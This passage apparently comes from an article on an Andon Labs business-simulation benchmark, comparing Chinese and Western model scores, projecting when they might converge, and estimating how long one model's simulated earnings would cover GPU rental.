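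Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models are about 111 days behind Western ones on this test, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The best Chinese score has been rising by $1,047 a month, compared with $822 for Western models, so Andon Labs projects that the trend lines will cross in October 2027. This may be optimistic, because Western models gain only about $3,000 in 111 days at their current rate, while GPT-6 Astra was $7,201 ahead of GLM-5.2. If both groups kept improving at those rates from their actual scores, Chinese models would need about 32 months to catch up.

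Competition may widen the gap between models. In the July Arena game, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200, while GPT-5.6 Sol had about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 about $7,000. That was only one round, and a single bad deal could account for much of the difference.

GLM-5.2's balance of $8,314 after a simulated year could pay for inference priced per text token, but it wouldn't cover the rent on a dedicated machine for a large model for long. The leading open-weight models need several data-centre GPUs. Eight H100s at Akash's average price would cost about $524 a day, so the balance would last about 16 days.
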